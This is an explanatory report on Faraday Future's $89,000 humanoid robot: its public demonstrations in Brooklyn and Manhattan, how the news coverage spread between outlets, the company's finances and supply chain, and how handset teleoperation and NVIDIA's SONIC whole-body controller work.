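# Faraday Future's public test of an $89,000 humanoid robot in Brooklyn Bridge Park

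## The demonstration in Brooklyn Bridge Park as reporters described it

On Sunday 25 October 2026, the California company Faraday Future walked a life-sized humanoid robot among visitors to Brooklyn Bridge Park, on the New York waterfront. The robot sang to children, danced and posed for photographs. Hong Rao, the company's chief technology officer, steered it with a small handset. Staff said they hoped it could eventually work as a nanny, a teacher or a companion. News outlets put its price at $89,000.

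Faraday Future, which has had trouble in its electric car business, now also sells robots. Washenko (2026) presented the robots as the company's latest pivot in *After successfully selling over 15 cars, Faraday Future would now like you*. The company disputes that word, according to the title of Mobility Engineering Technology's *Faraday Future Says New Robot Business Not a Pivot, but a Plus*. In a June press release, Faraday Future (2026) described itself as an "Embodied AI" company, meaning one that works on AI that senses and acts through a physical body.

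A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, and moves roughly like a person. Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person directs the robot's movements with a handset, a headset or a motion-capture suit. An autonomous robot chooses its own actions based on what it senses. A robot can be partly remote-controlled and partly autonomous. For example, a person may decide where it walks while software keeps it upright, or a person may steer its legs while a language model generates its speech. A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned to produce replies from large amounts of text.

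How much the demonstration shows about the robot's ability to look after children depends on how much the robot did without the engineer, Rao, controlling it. A babysitter has to notice what is happening and decide how to respond without an engineer standing by. If Rao picked every step and every song, the demonstration didn't test whether the robot could do that.

### Sunday in the park

The fullest account, *AI機械人現身公園學習互動* (2026), roughly "AI robot appears in park to learn interaction", appeared the next day in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). According to Sing Tao, the robot mingled with a crowd while Rao worked the remote control. Video showed many visitors who seemed unafraid of a machine as big as they were. It wandered through the park, sang to children and danced with the people around it. It also faced the Manhattan skyline, which the newspaper describes as enjoying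 the view. More than ten smiling women had their picture taken with it in front of the Brooklyn and Manhattan bridges.

The accompanying staff, whom Sing Tao does not name, said they wanted the robot to learn to "interact" and "develop affection" so that it could eventually serve as a nanny, teacher or companion. The staff's words were translated from English into Chinese and back into English here, which made two of the terms less precise. The Chinese phrase for developing affection normally describes two parties growing close, so it is unclear whether the company wants the robot to acquire something like feelings or wants people to become fond of the robot. The word for "companion" can also mean a spouse or life partner, but "companion" is the safer reading because English coverage of the same event mentioned companionship.

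That coverage, IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026), also reports that the developers collected data while the robot was among the visitors, which Sing Tao's version does not mention. Its summary gives the purpose as "future applications". The data could include video of the crowd, sound, the robot's joint movements, Rao's commands, or all of these. What was recorded matters a good deal, both for what a robot could learn from it and for the people in the recordings.

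### One report and its retellings

Most of this probably comes from the New York Post, which Sing Tao credits with the report that Faraday Future designed the robot and that Rao was operating it. Sing Tao prints Rao's name in Chinese characters and marks them as a transliteration, meaning they were guessed from the spelling. This suggests that the article relies closely on an English one, since a reporter who had spoken to Rao in the park could have asked him for the correct characters.

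IBTimes UK published about 80 minutes before Sing Tao, so it did not copy Sing Tao's article. Both articles report the same price, the same remote control and the same three future jobs, most likely because both outlets worked from the Post. Neither article shows the robot. Sing Tao used a stock picture, and IBTimes UK used a stock photograph of a robotic hand, captioned as illustrative. The two articles should therefore count as roughly one source. IBTimes UK also mentions data collection, but the origin of that detail is uncertain.

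The Christian Post's *Robotics company Faraday Future promotes $90K AI-powered Humanoid robot in NYC* (2026) rounds the price to $90,000 and describes New Yorkers gawking at the robot over the weekend with a mix of emotions, while Sing Tao describes a cheerful and fearless crowd. Both descriptions can be true of a busy park on a Sunday, since a video of people dancing with a robot will not include the people who walked around it.

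The physical events are the best-supported part of the story. Bystanders could see the robot walk and dance, hear singing come from it, and watch Rao with the handset, and there is video. The handset is especially believable because a company trying to sell an AI robot has no reason to invent a man steering it.

Faraday Future's staff described the robot as a nanny, teacher and companion in the hope of what it might become, and Sing Tao does not quote them as claiming that it can do these jobs today. Since they work for the company that sells the robot, their remarks are good evidence of what Faraday Future wants but almost no evidence of what the robot can do.

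The claim that the robot was learning has received less scrutiny than it deserves. Sing Tao's text attributes it to staff, but the headlines in Sing Tao and IBTimes UK state it as fact. Visitors could not have told by watching whether the robot was learning or only following a handset. Developers may use recordings from the park to train software, which can fairly be called learning, but that would happen afterwards on a computer and would depend on what they recorded.

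### The robot that came in March

Sing Tao also says Brooklyn Bridge Park has become a hot spot for humanoid robots, since one had played with children there in March. That robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The clip of it is easy to confuse with the October event because both involved a humanoid and children in the same park in the same year.

Humanoid.guide's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Draws Crowds in NYC Park* describes footage that The Independent published on 28 March 2026. The Nerd Stash's *‘Excited for the Future or Lowkey Terrified’* appears to concern the same sighting, but in its headline the robot "chases" the children. Humanoid.guide instead describes the robot running and playing with the children while they follow it.

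The G1 is 4 feet 3 inches tall and weighs 77 pounds, about the size of a schoolchild. Faraday Future's current full-size model is about 5 feet 8 inches tall, according to Techlicious' *Faraday Future Brings Its Full Robot Lineup to Automate 2026*. A child who enjoys running around with a child-sized robot may not like one as tall as a parent, and a fall by the larger machine could also be more dangerous. The March clip is therefore weak evidence of how children get on with Faraday Future's robot.

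It also reveals little about autonomy. Humanoid.guide notes that the G1 appeared untethered and praises its real-time responsiveness in an uncontrolled public place. But a robot controlled from a wireless handset would also have no cable, and a skilled operator could make it respond in real time. In October, at least one report named the person with the controls. Without that detail, people watching the video from Brooklyn could have thought the robot was dancing on its own.

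### Two appearances in Manhattan

A humanoid robot also walked in Manhattan around the same weekend. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026), from the network's New York station, describes it stopping pedestrians in their tracks, and the station's video title includes the words "curiosity, concern". The headline and summary do not name the manufacturer. The robot was likely Faraday Future's, because the station's footage is dated 26 October and The Christian Post reported a weekend promotion in the city, but only the dates link the two.

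The December appearance is much better documented because Agence France-Presse (AFP) covered it in detail. AFP's English report, carried by Japan Today as *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, gives the robot's name as Futurist and its price as $89,000. On Thursday 3 December, the robot walked down Fifth Avenue through the Christmas shopping crowds without bumping into anyone. It made a heart shape with its hands, posed outside a shoe shop and danced a decent Charleston. Dozens of people from the lunchtime crowd gathered, many filming in silence. One passer-by called it "freaky", and a man in a suit shook his head.

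Futurist also stopped at a hot dog stand and stood there silently, to the seller's bemusement. AFP joked that it was taking in the price list and that it "declined to comment". The robot may not have been reading the sign it faced, and AFP simply got no answers to its questions. AFP adds that the robot can respond to voice prompts when properly set up, and that onlookers recorded its attempts to answer questions, so its silence does not show that it is unable to talk. It does show that the robot could not be relied on to hold a conversation, even on a day the company had chosen and in front of an international news agency. That hardly matters for a shop-window attraction, but a robot babysitter would need to answer a child asking for help without anyone first checking its settings.

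The robot's speech did work at the end of the outing, when it lowered itself into its travel case and narrated as it leaned back and raised its ankles to head level. That sequence is the same every time, so the narration could have been a fixed recording, but AFP does not say whether it was.

AFP also doesn't say who was steering. It credits Futurist with moving along the pavement without a collision, but a person with a handset could have steered it around obstacles, as Rao could have in Brooklyn. That an operator was nearby is still an assumption, though a natural one after October.

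Jerry Wang, the executive chairman of the robotics business, described milder uses on the record than those on the October list. AFP reports that the company is pitching the robot first as a parenting aide, whose built-in ChatGPT can help children with homework. Wang also suggested that it could check in hotel guests and greet customers in bars and restaurants, and said that it speaks 30 to 40 languages. He left clearing tables to future versions, which implies that this one cannot do it and is some way from being ready to look after a toddler. Wang also said that the next generation will grow up living with robots, and that parents would therefore love their children "to get familiar with the robot". This may be the best clue that the staff in Brooklyn, when they spoke of affection, meant people's affection for the robot.

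The full-sized model draws the crowds but is a very small part of what the company ships. Wang put its sales at around a dozen, while *Faraday Future Launches 5 New Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) had reported in September that the company had delivered more than 500 robots of all kinds and wanted to reach 2,000 by the end of the year.

AFP's story is also useful as a check on how these reports change as they travel, since several versions of it exist side by side:

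| Detail | Japan Today (English) | Noovo Info (French) | Yasemin (Turkish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size robots sold | around a dozen | about ten | 12 |
| Languages | 30 to 40 | 30 or 40 | more than 40 |
| Homework help | it can help | it is supposed to be able to help | it can help |

Noovo Info's *Un robot humanoïde dopé à l'IA tente de séduire des New-Yorkais sceptiques* (2026) carries AFP's own French text. Yasemin's Turkish article, *Robotlar sokağa indi! Yapay zeka destekli robot tezgahları gezdi, insanlarla sohbet etti* (2026), follows AFP's story closely, but its headline describes the robot chatting with people and its opening describes it shopping. In AFP's story, the robot would not talk to the press. All of this retelling took place within two days. The Post's October report was retold in a similar way, so small details of that Sunday, such as the staff's exact words, may not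 be exact.

Faraday Future's December outing resembled an earlier humanoid's walk down Fifth Avenue, and both involved hot dogs. In August 2025, as Kurt Knutsson reported for Fox News, a Unitree humanoid went into a shoe shop there, tried on sneakers, posed for selfies and picked up a hot dog. KraneShares, an investment firm, had arranged the walk to promote a fund that holds AI and robotics shares.

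### Which robot, and what kind of test

None of the accounts of the Sunday in Brooklyn quoted here gives the model's name, but the evidence strongly suggests it was the All-New Futurist, the full-size humanoid that the company brought out in June 2026. The company lists that model at $89,900, which would explain why some outlets wrote $89,000 and another $90K. The original Futurist cost only $34,990. AFP also gave the $89,000 price in December for a robot it called Futurist, and its photo caption described the machine as "all-new". The exact version is still uncertain because, according to Koetsier, Futurist was by September a series in a catalogue of nine configurations.

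When Faraday Future first went into robots, it meant the original Futurist for professional roles. The smaller Master was for children, and was supposed to play with them and keep them at their homework, Mobility Engineering Technology reported. By the autumn, staff were describing the full-size robot as a future nanny. The new model may be better suited to children than the original Futurist. Staff may also have described it that way because a parent in the park was asking the questions, and the full-size robot may simply be the one that gets photographed.

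Sing Tao does not say when the afternoon demonstration began or how long it lasted, so the robot may have been among the visitors for twenty minutes or for most of the day. Twenty minutes without a mishap, with an engineer at the controls, would be very weak evidence of safety, and several hours would be somewhat stronger. Sing Tao also does not say how many children came close, whether the robot stumbled, or whether Rao had to step in.

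The robot's voice could have come from a recording that Rao started from the handset, a person speaking and singing through a loudspeaker, or a language model producing the words on the spot. Neither Sing Tao's account nor IBTimes UK's summary makes clear which it was. Only generated speech would bear on whether the robot could keep a child company by itself, since toys have played recordings for decades and a live voice would be a person's. The ChatGPT connection that AFP described in December makes it possible that the speech in October was generated, though a recording would be an easier way to produce a song.

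The reports use different words for the event. IBTimes UK wrote that the company "tested" the robot among visitors, but its summary said the company "demonstrated" it. The Christian Post used "promotes". A demonstration or promotion can succeed by drawing attention, while a test needs a question that could come out either way and a record of the result.

Remote-controlled robots have appeared in public in Brooklyn before. Gothamist's *These 'trash bots' have been helping keep Brooklyn's Albee Square clean* (2023) reported that two wheeled trash cans spent two weeks in the summer of 2023 rolling up to people who were finishing lunch in the square. They were part of a study by Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York, whose researchers said they wanted to learn how people behave around robots in public spaces. Remote control is no obstacle to a study of that kind, because its subject is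 the people. Faraday Future could have run one in Brooklyn Bridge Park with the same handset, for instance by counting how many children approached the robot, how near they came and how many backed away. Staff described an aim to Sing Tao, and IBTimes UK reported that developers collected data. Neither outlet mentions a measure or a result, so until the company publishes one, the event is best described as a demonstration.

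## What Faraday Future's own documents say about the robot and the company

Faraday Future's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, so US securities law requires the company to report its finances and major deals. It also regularly issues press releases, including a weekly update for investors. All of this information comes from the company selling the robot, but its financial statements deserve more trust than its descriptions of the product, because a company that misstates its revenue risks lawsuits and a penalty from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Saying that a robot is "designed to support" home assistance describes only an intention, and nobody could prove the statement false.

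The robot may no longer have belonged directly to Faraday Future on the day it walked through the park. The company had completed the sale of its robot business two days earlier, on 23 October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Faraday Future closes $200M robotics sale to FFR* (2026), an automated summary of the SEC filing. The buyer, FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem Inc. (FFR), paid in its own shares at a formula price of $200 million. Gasgoo's *FFAI Q3 Report* (2026), from a news service on the Chinese car industry, adds that Faraday Future will own about 66% of FFR once shareholders approve, and will continue to include FFR's results in its own. Faraday Future's founder, Jia Yueting (YT Jia), is FFR's chief executive, and Jerry Wang is its executive chairman. Both keep their posts at Faraday Future. Because the same people were on both sides of the deal, it's still fair to call Faraday Future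 the seller of the robot, but the $200 million price is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay for the business.

### The June 2026 specification

Faraday Future (2026) published the main figures for the All-New Futurist on 23 June, during the Automate trade show in Chicago.

| Feature | All-New Futurist |
|---|---|
| Height | about 5 feet 8 inches |
| Weight | about 121 pounds (55 kg) |
| Degrees of freedom | 31, without the hands |
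| Peak knee torque | 320 newton-metres |
| Battery | 1,152 watt-hours, in two packs |
| Claimed running time | about six hours |
| Price | $89,900, including a $10,000 skills package |

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. Thirty-one are plenty for walking, waving and dancing. But the count excludes the hands, and much of looking after a small child is done by hand, such as doing up buttons or cutting up food. The count also doesn't measure software, and a robot with every joint it needs may still lack the software to tie a shoelace.

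Torque is turning force. A torque of 320 newton-metres on a lower leg about 40 centimetres long produces a push of about 800 newtons at the foot, roughly the weight of an 80-kilogram person. One knee could therefore lift more than the robot's whole weight, at least briefly.

The battery limits how long the robot could keep that up. Running for six hours on 1,152 watt-hours means using an average of 192 watts, a little more than three 60-watt light bulbs, for the computers, sensors and every motor in the body. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by the speed of rotation, so a single knee at peak torque would use the full 192 watts while turning at only 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, per second. A person's knee usually straightens faster than that when getting up from a chair. The claims about peak torque and six-hour runtime are compatible because a peak lasts only a moment, but they can't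 describe the same kind of work. Six hours is plausible for a robot that mostly stands, talks and strolls. At twice the average power, the battery would last three hours.

The company calls the six hours "continuous operation" but does not define the term in the release, so a buyer would have to guess what the robot was doing during that time. Even if it was working throughout, its battery would run out before the end of a parent's eight-hour workday. Faraday Future promised autonomous charging only for a later Ultra version, due by the end of 2026, so someone has to keep the standard robot's batteries charged.

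### What the price includes and what the robot is for

The first Futurist, in February 2026, cost $39,990, made up of $34,990 for the robot and $5,000 for a skills package. The June model costs $89,900 with its package, about two and a quarter times as much. Some of the increase paid for a lighter body. The company says the new robot weighs about 14% less than its predecessor, which would put the old one at about 140 pounds. The skills package also doubled in price. Charging separately for skills suggests that a buyer pays first for the body and then for much of what it can do, so part of the $89,000 price is for software.

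Faraday Future says it designed the All-New Futurist for academic research, commercial applications and "real-world deployment". The uses listed in the June release include reception, guided services, hosting, education, warehouse handling, flexible industrial work and "selected home-assistance scenarios". The company has also named companion care. These are very different jobs. A receptionist robot can stand in one place and answer the same few questions, and a research robot is useful even when it fails, because researchers want to find out why. A companion for a child would have to cope with whatever the child did next. Nothing in the June specification shows whether the robot could do this, and the release reports no trial of the robot in any of these roles.

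A plan for 2027 better shows how far the company has got with robots that work alone. According to Gasgoo, FFR intends to validate the inspection workflows of a product called Robot Management System 1.0 in the first half of that year. It then plans to verify unattended operation and run pilots at customers' sites. This is one product, apparently for inspection work, and the All-New Futurist may be further along or further behind. Still, inspecting a site is an easier job to leave to a robot than minding a toddler, and the company has yet to verify unattended operation even for inspection.

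### Marketing claims and risk statements

US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they warn investors about the risks. Faraday Future's releases therefore often end with a long paragraph of risks, much of it boilerplate about earthquakes and pandemics. The specific warnings are the useful ones, and like the handset in Brooklyn, they are believable because they don't help to sell robots.

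In a statement on new US import restrictions in the summer of 2026, Faraday Future claimed seven strategic advantages and described itself as the first US company to deliver both humanoid and "bionic" (four-legged) robots. It also warned that most of its robots come from a single OEM (original equipment manufacturer), a firm that builds robots for other companies to sell under their own names. The uncertainties it listed included its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning to stay in business and pay its bills, and its ability to pay its outstanding obligations, which it said it "currently lacks".

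Faraday Future warned that its non-binding preorders depend substantially on whether the businesses that placed them can find customers of their own. A preorder may therefore come from a reseller who has no buyer yet and can cancel. *Faraday Future Posts $331M Loss, Rolls Off FX Super One*, a summary of the company's 2025 results, gives early figures of 1,200 robot orders and 22 shipments.

The release also announced "positive institutional research coverage", a buy rating from a firm called Emerging Growth Research with a share price target of $30, up from $2. Because Faraday Future had just merged every 150 of its shares into one, the old target was equivalent to $300 for a new share, so the new target is 90% lower. The firm also changed its estimate of the number of shares, so its valuation of the whole company may have fallen by less. Faraday Future paid for the firm's report, according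 to a one-line disclosure near the end of the release.

The financial warnings matter to families who buy the robot as well as to shareholders. The robot will need repairs, and because it talks through ChatGPT, someone will have to maintain that connection. The company also lists its ability to cover future warranty claims among its risks.

### Who builds the robot

Press reports credited Faraday Future with designing the robot, but a company can design a robot without manufacturing it, and Faraday Future's own documents point to an outside manufacturer. The most direct evidence is the company's reliance on one OEM. The production schedule also supports this. Gasgoo reports that FFR expects the first robot body to leave the assembly line of its US plant in the first quarter of 2027, so the robot that walked through the park in October 2026 cannot have come from that line.

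The OEM is very probably Chinese. In its risk statements, Faraday Future mentions possible US review of its dealings with a Chinese OEM and uncertain tariffs on imports, "particularly from China". The company also describes, fairly openly, a business of importing other firms' machines. Under its "bridge strategy", it offers overseas robot makers a route into the American market and handles certification, sales and service for them. In the same statement, it says it may be the only practical route for some of those makers.

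None of this identifies the manufacturer. Two robots that look alike in photographs might have different motors or software, and firm identification would require a supply contract, customs record or certification file that names the factory. The full-size Futurist may also come from a different supplier than most of the range, since the warning covers only "most" of the robots.

Faraday Future responds to concerns about Chinese robots by pointing to its research, sales and service in the United States, where it says it is also developing its own "EAI Brain", the software meant to direct its robots. This may well be true, even if the robot's body is imported. For childcare, the software matters more than the body, but buyers cannot tell from the company's statement how much of the Futurist's behaviour comes from the EAI Brain, how much from the OEM and how much from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

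### US restrictions on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made advanced robots to its Covered List, which names equipment that the US government considers a threat to national security. Robots fall under the FCC because they contain radios, for instance to connect to Wi-Fi or a handset, and a new model with a radio generally needs the agency's authorisation before anyone can sell it in the US. Ma (2026) explains in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that new models of advanced robots made outside the United States can no longer, in principle, get this authorisation.

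The rule applies to robots from any foreign country, although *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) calls China the real target. Faraday Future described the restrictions as applying to robots made in China. A company that relied on that description could spend money moving its orders to a factory in Vietnam, for example, where the rule would still apply.

Faraday Future, citing the FCC, says that under the rule owners may keep using their robots and shops may keep importing and selling models the agency had already approved. Ma reports that Unitree, which makes the G1 seen in the park in March, also told investors that its main existing products remain authorised. The rule is a problem for future models, and Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, found that Chinese robot makers were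 still working out in early August how it would affect them.

Faraday Future said after the rule that the FCC had certified all the products it was then producing and selling. That should include the All-New Futurist, which came out in June, so its appearances in Brooklyn and on Fifth Avenue would be consistent with the restrictions. The certification covers radio equipment, not whether the robot is safe around children. It is less clear how the company's later robots comply. In September it launched five more, priced from $9,990 to $137,900, as Koetsier reported. If a foreign factory builds them, the company must have secured their authorisation before 28 July, sold them as variants of an approved model or obtained some exemption. The same applies to the Ultra version of the Futurist, which the company promises will be able to charge itself.

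This gives FFR a practical reason, beyond patriotism, for its American factory, where it aims to start production by the end of 2026. Whether its robots would count as American might then depend on how much of the work happens there, since assembling imported legs and arms may not satisfy a rule aimed at foreign production.

### From electric cars to robots

Faraday Future began in 2014 as a maker of luxury electric cars. By June 2026 it had sold a little over 15, according to the headline of Washenko's article. The company announced in its 2025 results that the retired footballer Andrés Iniesta had become the first owner of a newer model, the FX Super One. It also collected more than 11,000 non-binding preorders for the car, but by the end of 2025 its California factory had got only as far as a first pre-production vehicle. Its operating loss for that year was $331 million, including $146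 million from writing down the value of its assets.

Faraday Future introduced the robots on 4 February 2026, in three series called Futurist, Master and Aegis. In May the company postponed full-scale car production until it could secure long-term funding, according to Benzinga's *Faraday Future Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). From then on, it put humanoid and four-legged robots first, with "automotive robots", its new name for cars, as a "complementary focus" (Faraday Future, 2026). *Q+A* (Luo, 2026), the Los Angeles Business Journal's June interview with Jerry Wang, still presented the change as a key pivot that the company was assessing. The company disputes the word "pivot", but its accounts support the term, since robots brought in about $1.1 million of its $1.15 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

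That revenue is tiny for a listed company, though it was up from $37,000 a year earlier. The quarter's net loss fell from $222.2 million to $9.8 million year on year. Gasgoo warns against reading this as a recovery, because the company had cut its car work and staff costs, reversed some earlier expenses and avoided a repeat of the previous year's huge write-down. *法拉第未来 2026 财年半年报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the half-year results, shows a much larger net loss of $81.3 million for the first half of 2026. At the end of June, Faraday Future owed $278 million in total, and its assets exceeded its debts by only $1.4 million.

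*贾跃亭FFR机器人业务前九个月收入约230万美元，毛利率约26%* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that the robot business had revenue of about $2.3 million and a gross profit of $593,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods, and the company often advertises that it earns one on its robots. After wages, development and all other expenses, the business lost about $27.4 million, of which its parent covered $24.4 million. At the same margin, it would have needed revenue of more than $100 million to break even. These figures are unaudited, and Faraday Future lists "material weaknesses" in its financial controls among its risks, so the exact amounts may change, but only an enormous correction would make the business profitable.

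### Shipments and the dozen full-size robots

The company's shipment totals have grown quickly all the same:

| By the end of (2026) | Robots shipped in total | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March | 22 | |
| June | 242 | 220 |
| July | 394 | 152 |
| August | 552 | 158 |
| September | 817 | 265 |
| October | 1,168 | 351 |

The August total comes from secwatch.observer's *Faraday Future regains Nasdaq equity compliance; EAI robot sales hit 552 units* (2026), and the October figures come from Faraday Future's *FFR Sold and Shipped 351 Robot Devices in October* (2026). The September total is the October total minus October's shipments. Gasgoo points out that these are all the company's own counts. To reach its target of about 2,000 for the year, the company would need to ship about 416 robots a month in November and December, well above its October record.

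The dozen or so full-size robots Wang counted in December amount to about 1% of the October total. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the range has more than 20 models and the total counts the cheapest, at $299, the same as one that costs $89,900.

Most of the shipped robots must be cheap, judging by revenue. Dividing $2.3 million by the 817 robots shipped by the end of September gives about $2,800 each. The average fell from around $5,000 in the first half of the year to about $1,900 in the third quarter, so the growth has come mainly from the cheaper end of the range. Faraday Future says it takes payment before delivery, so late payments should not distort these averages. If all twelve full-size robots were All-New Futurists that customers had bought at full price by September, they would account for almost $1.1 million of the revenue, and the other 805 robots would average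 about $1,500.

FFR may also be renting out some full-size robots rather than selling them. It runs a rental platform, RoboShare, which 凤凰网 says is focusing on rentals and on-site service around San Francisco at the end of 2026. RoboShare plans to enter the trade-show business in Chicago and Dallas in early 2027, and to expand from New York to cities such as Boston and Miami. A robot that can dance and pose for photographs suits trade shows, and walking one through a crowded New York park is a sensible way to advertise it for that work.

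A dozen sales also mean that very few people outside the company can have lived with the robot. Wang did not say how many of the buyers were families. Even if all twelve robots had gone to homes with children and each had spent a year there without a serious accident, that record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a serious accident in about one home in five every year.

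## How a person steers a humanoid robot and what the robot does itself

A small handset like the one Rao held in Brooklyn usually has a couple of thumbsticks and some buttons. The All-New Futurist has 31 degrees of freedom, not counting its hands, so Rao could not have moved the joints one by one. Software must have turned his commands into steps and kept the robot upright as it walked, and it probably supplied the dance moves as well.

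Faraday Future says the robot works with SONIC, a whole-body controller from the chip company NVIDIA. This software turns a simple command, such as "walk forward", into coordinated movements of all the joints while keeping the robot balanced. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller in enough detail to trace how a push of the thumbstick moves the motors. The researchers ran it on Unitree's G1, which has 29 motorised joints and is the model that played with children in the park in March.

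### From the thumbstick to the motors

Four loops run at the same time on a computer inside the robot:

| Layer | Times per second | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 | Reads the handset, headset or other source of commands |
| Planner | up to 10 | Works out the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement |
| Tracker | 50 | Sets a target angle for every joint and corrects the balance |
| Motor commands | 500 | Sends the latest targets to the motors |

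Suppose the robot is standing still and the operator pushes the stick forward to command one metre per second. The planner first calculates where the robot should be one second later. This target is about half a metre ahead, rather than a full metre, because the planner smooths the command with the equation for a critically damped spring, which also describes a good door closer that shuts a door quickly without slamming it. For a start from rest, the fraction of the distance left after *t* seconds is (1 + *ct*/2)e^(−*ct*/2), where a larger *c* means a quicker response. Luo and colleagues set *c* to about 3.5 for position, which leaves 48% of the distance after one second. For turning they set it to about 13.9, which completes more than 99% of the turn in the same time. The smoothing also protects the robot if the operator yanks the stick from full forward to full back.

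The planner then fills in the movement between the robot's current pose and that goal, including the swing of the arms. It was trained on recordings of people. The operator can choose a style, such as a happy, stealthy or drunken walk.

The tracker compares this planned movement with what the body is doing. Its inputs cover the last fifth of a second: the joint angles and speeds, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and the tracker's own recent outputs. It uses these to compute a target angle for each joint. Each motor then acts like a spring with a damper, pushing harder the further the joint is from its target and less hard if the joint is already moving fast. If somebody shoves the robot, the sensor readings change, and within about a fiftieth of a second the tracker sets new targets that move a foot or a hip to prevent a fall.

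The tracker does not take camera images as input, so a robot with only a handset and this controller would not avoid a pram on its own. Avoiding the pram requires either a person who can see it or another program that processes camera or distance data.

The operator makes the kind of decision parents hire a babysitter to make, such as whether to go towards a crying child or away from one, and the software works out how to move the robot's joints. The operator supplies two or three numbers, for speed, direction of travel and perhaps which way the robot faces. At 50 updates a second, a controller for the Futurist's 31 joints would set 31 × 50 = 1,550 target angles every second, or almost 1.9 million in a twenty-minute walk. The motor loop runs ten times faster but mostly repeats the latest targets.

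### How NVIDIA trained the controller

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. An untrained robot falls over constantly, so NVIDIA did the training in simulation. It ran 4,096 simulated robots on each of 128 graphics processors, more than half a million at once, for seven days.

They practised movements from about 700 hours of motion capture, in which sensors record how people move. The performers walked, danced, gestured, fought with swords and staggered like zombies. The researchers fitted these movements to the G1's proportions and removed those it could not perform, which left 611 hours, or about 110 million frames.

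The score measured how closely the simulated robot copied the recording. For the head, wrists and ankles, the score was e^(−*d*²/0.01), where *d* is the error in metres. A robot with all five points 10 centimetres out of place earned 37% of the available score, and at 20 centimetres it earned 2%. The robot lost points for jerky commands, for forcing joints to their limits and for touching anything with parts other than its wrists and ankles. Earlier methods often needed a separate scoring rule for each skill, but one rule is enough for copying because a recording, such as one of a dance, already specifies where every limb should be.

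A simulated floor is never quite like a real one, so the researchers varied the friction, shifted the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres, pushed it at random and added errors to the movements it had to copy. A controller that has coped with all these variations has a fair chance of working in the real world. However, the score did not take into account anyone standing nearby.

In simulation, the largest version followed 99.6% of movements of kinds absent from its training, compared with 98.0% for a version with about one thirty-fifth as many parameters. An attempt failed if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot differed by more than 25 centimetres from its height in the recording. The real G1 completed 123 of 124 sequences, with one attempt at each. When the researchers dropped an 11-kilogram object onto the robot from above head height, the robot kept its balance and carried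 on.

These are strong results for balance, and they make it plausible that a humanoid can dance in a park without anyone controlling its leg joints. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because one failure in 124 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 4%. The real robot's feet landed less accurately than the simulated ones, with an average error of 5.4 centimetres against 2.9. That difference hardly matters on an open promenade, but it could matter a great deal if a toddler's fingers are near the robot's feet.

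Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally address safety and that the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic movements. They show it failing at a zombie crawl and at sitting cross-legged. They had also removed stair climbing and seated activities from the training data. These gaps matter for a robot meant to work as a nanny, since small children spend much of their time on the floor and many homes have stairs.

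### Whether SONIC was running in the park

The company claims that the All-New Futurist is the first full-size humanoid in the US to support SONIC natively, according to Techlicious, which presents this as useful mainly to robotics researchers. Support means that an owner can run the software, but it does not show that Rao was running it that Sunday. The robot's manufacturer could have supplied a different controller that also lets it walk and dance.

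NVIDIA's success rates would not automatically apply to the Futurist either. The network in the paper produces 29 joint targets for a robot the size of a schoolchild, so somebody would have to retrain or adapt it for a taller, heavier robot with 31 joints. The paper is a good guide to how a handset can control a humanoid, but Faraday Future would need to publish its own tests to show how well this works on the Futurist.

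### Handset steering and full-body control

SONIC can also take its movements directly from a person. In the fullest version, the operator wears a headset and two ankle trackers and holds a controller in each hand. This equipment sends 87 numbers per update, and the robot copies the operator's whole body, including the fingers. In a lighter version without the ankle trackers, the operator controls the robot's head, hands and height, while the planner handles the legs. The system can also copy a person from ordinary video, or generate movements from typed instructions or music.

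The simplest option is a stored routine. The operator picks and starts a recorded movement, and the tracker follows it to the end. The tracker works the same way wherever the movement comes from, so viewers cannot tell from a video of a dancing robot whether the dance came from a file, from music or from somebody dancing in a headset off camera.

Rao could not have used his handset to act out a dance for the robot to copy, and nobody reported a second operator. The robot's moves in Brooklyn therefore probably came from stored routines or from software that generated them. Stored routines also suit moves like the heart shape and the Charleston on Fifth Avenue.

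A visitor could learn more about how the robot is controlled by asking for the same dance twice. A stored routine would look nearly identical each time, apart from small corrections for balance, while a person in a headset would vary it. The visitor could also hold out an unfamiliar object at an odd height. A robot limited to walking commands and stored gestures could not reach for it, so a successful reach could mean either a hidden headset operator or real autonomy. Telling those apart would require disconnecting every operator and then having someone step into the robot's path.

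### Where the voice comes from

Speech runs separately from steering. In a generated conversation, a microphone picks up the question, speech recognition turns it into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Any of these steps can fail. Street noise may defeat the speech recognition, leaving the language model without a question to answer, which is one possible explanation for the Futurist's silence at the hot dog stand.

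The robot's face is no help. It has digital eyes but no mouth, as AFP's report in Japan Today notes, so nobody can check whether its lips match the words. Onlookers would have to judge by how the voice behaves:

| What a visitor tries | Recording | Language model | Person talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks an unexpected question | No relevant answer | Relevant answer, often after a pause | Relevant answer |
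| Asks for the same thing twice | Identical words and timing | Wording may change | Wording and tone usually change |
| Asks what is happening nearby | No relevant answer | Can answer only if it receives camera images | Can answer if the person can see or hear |
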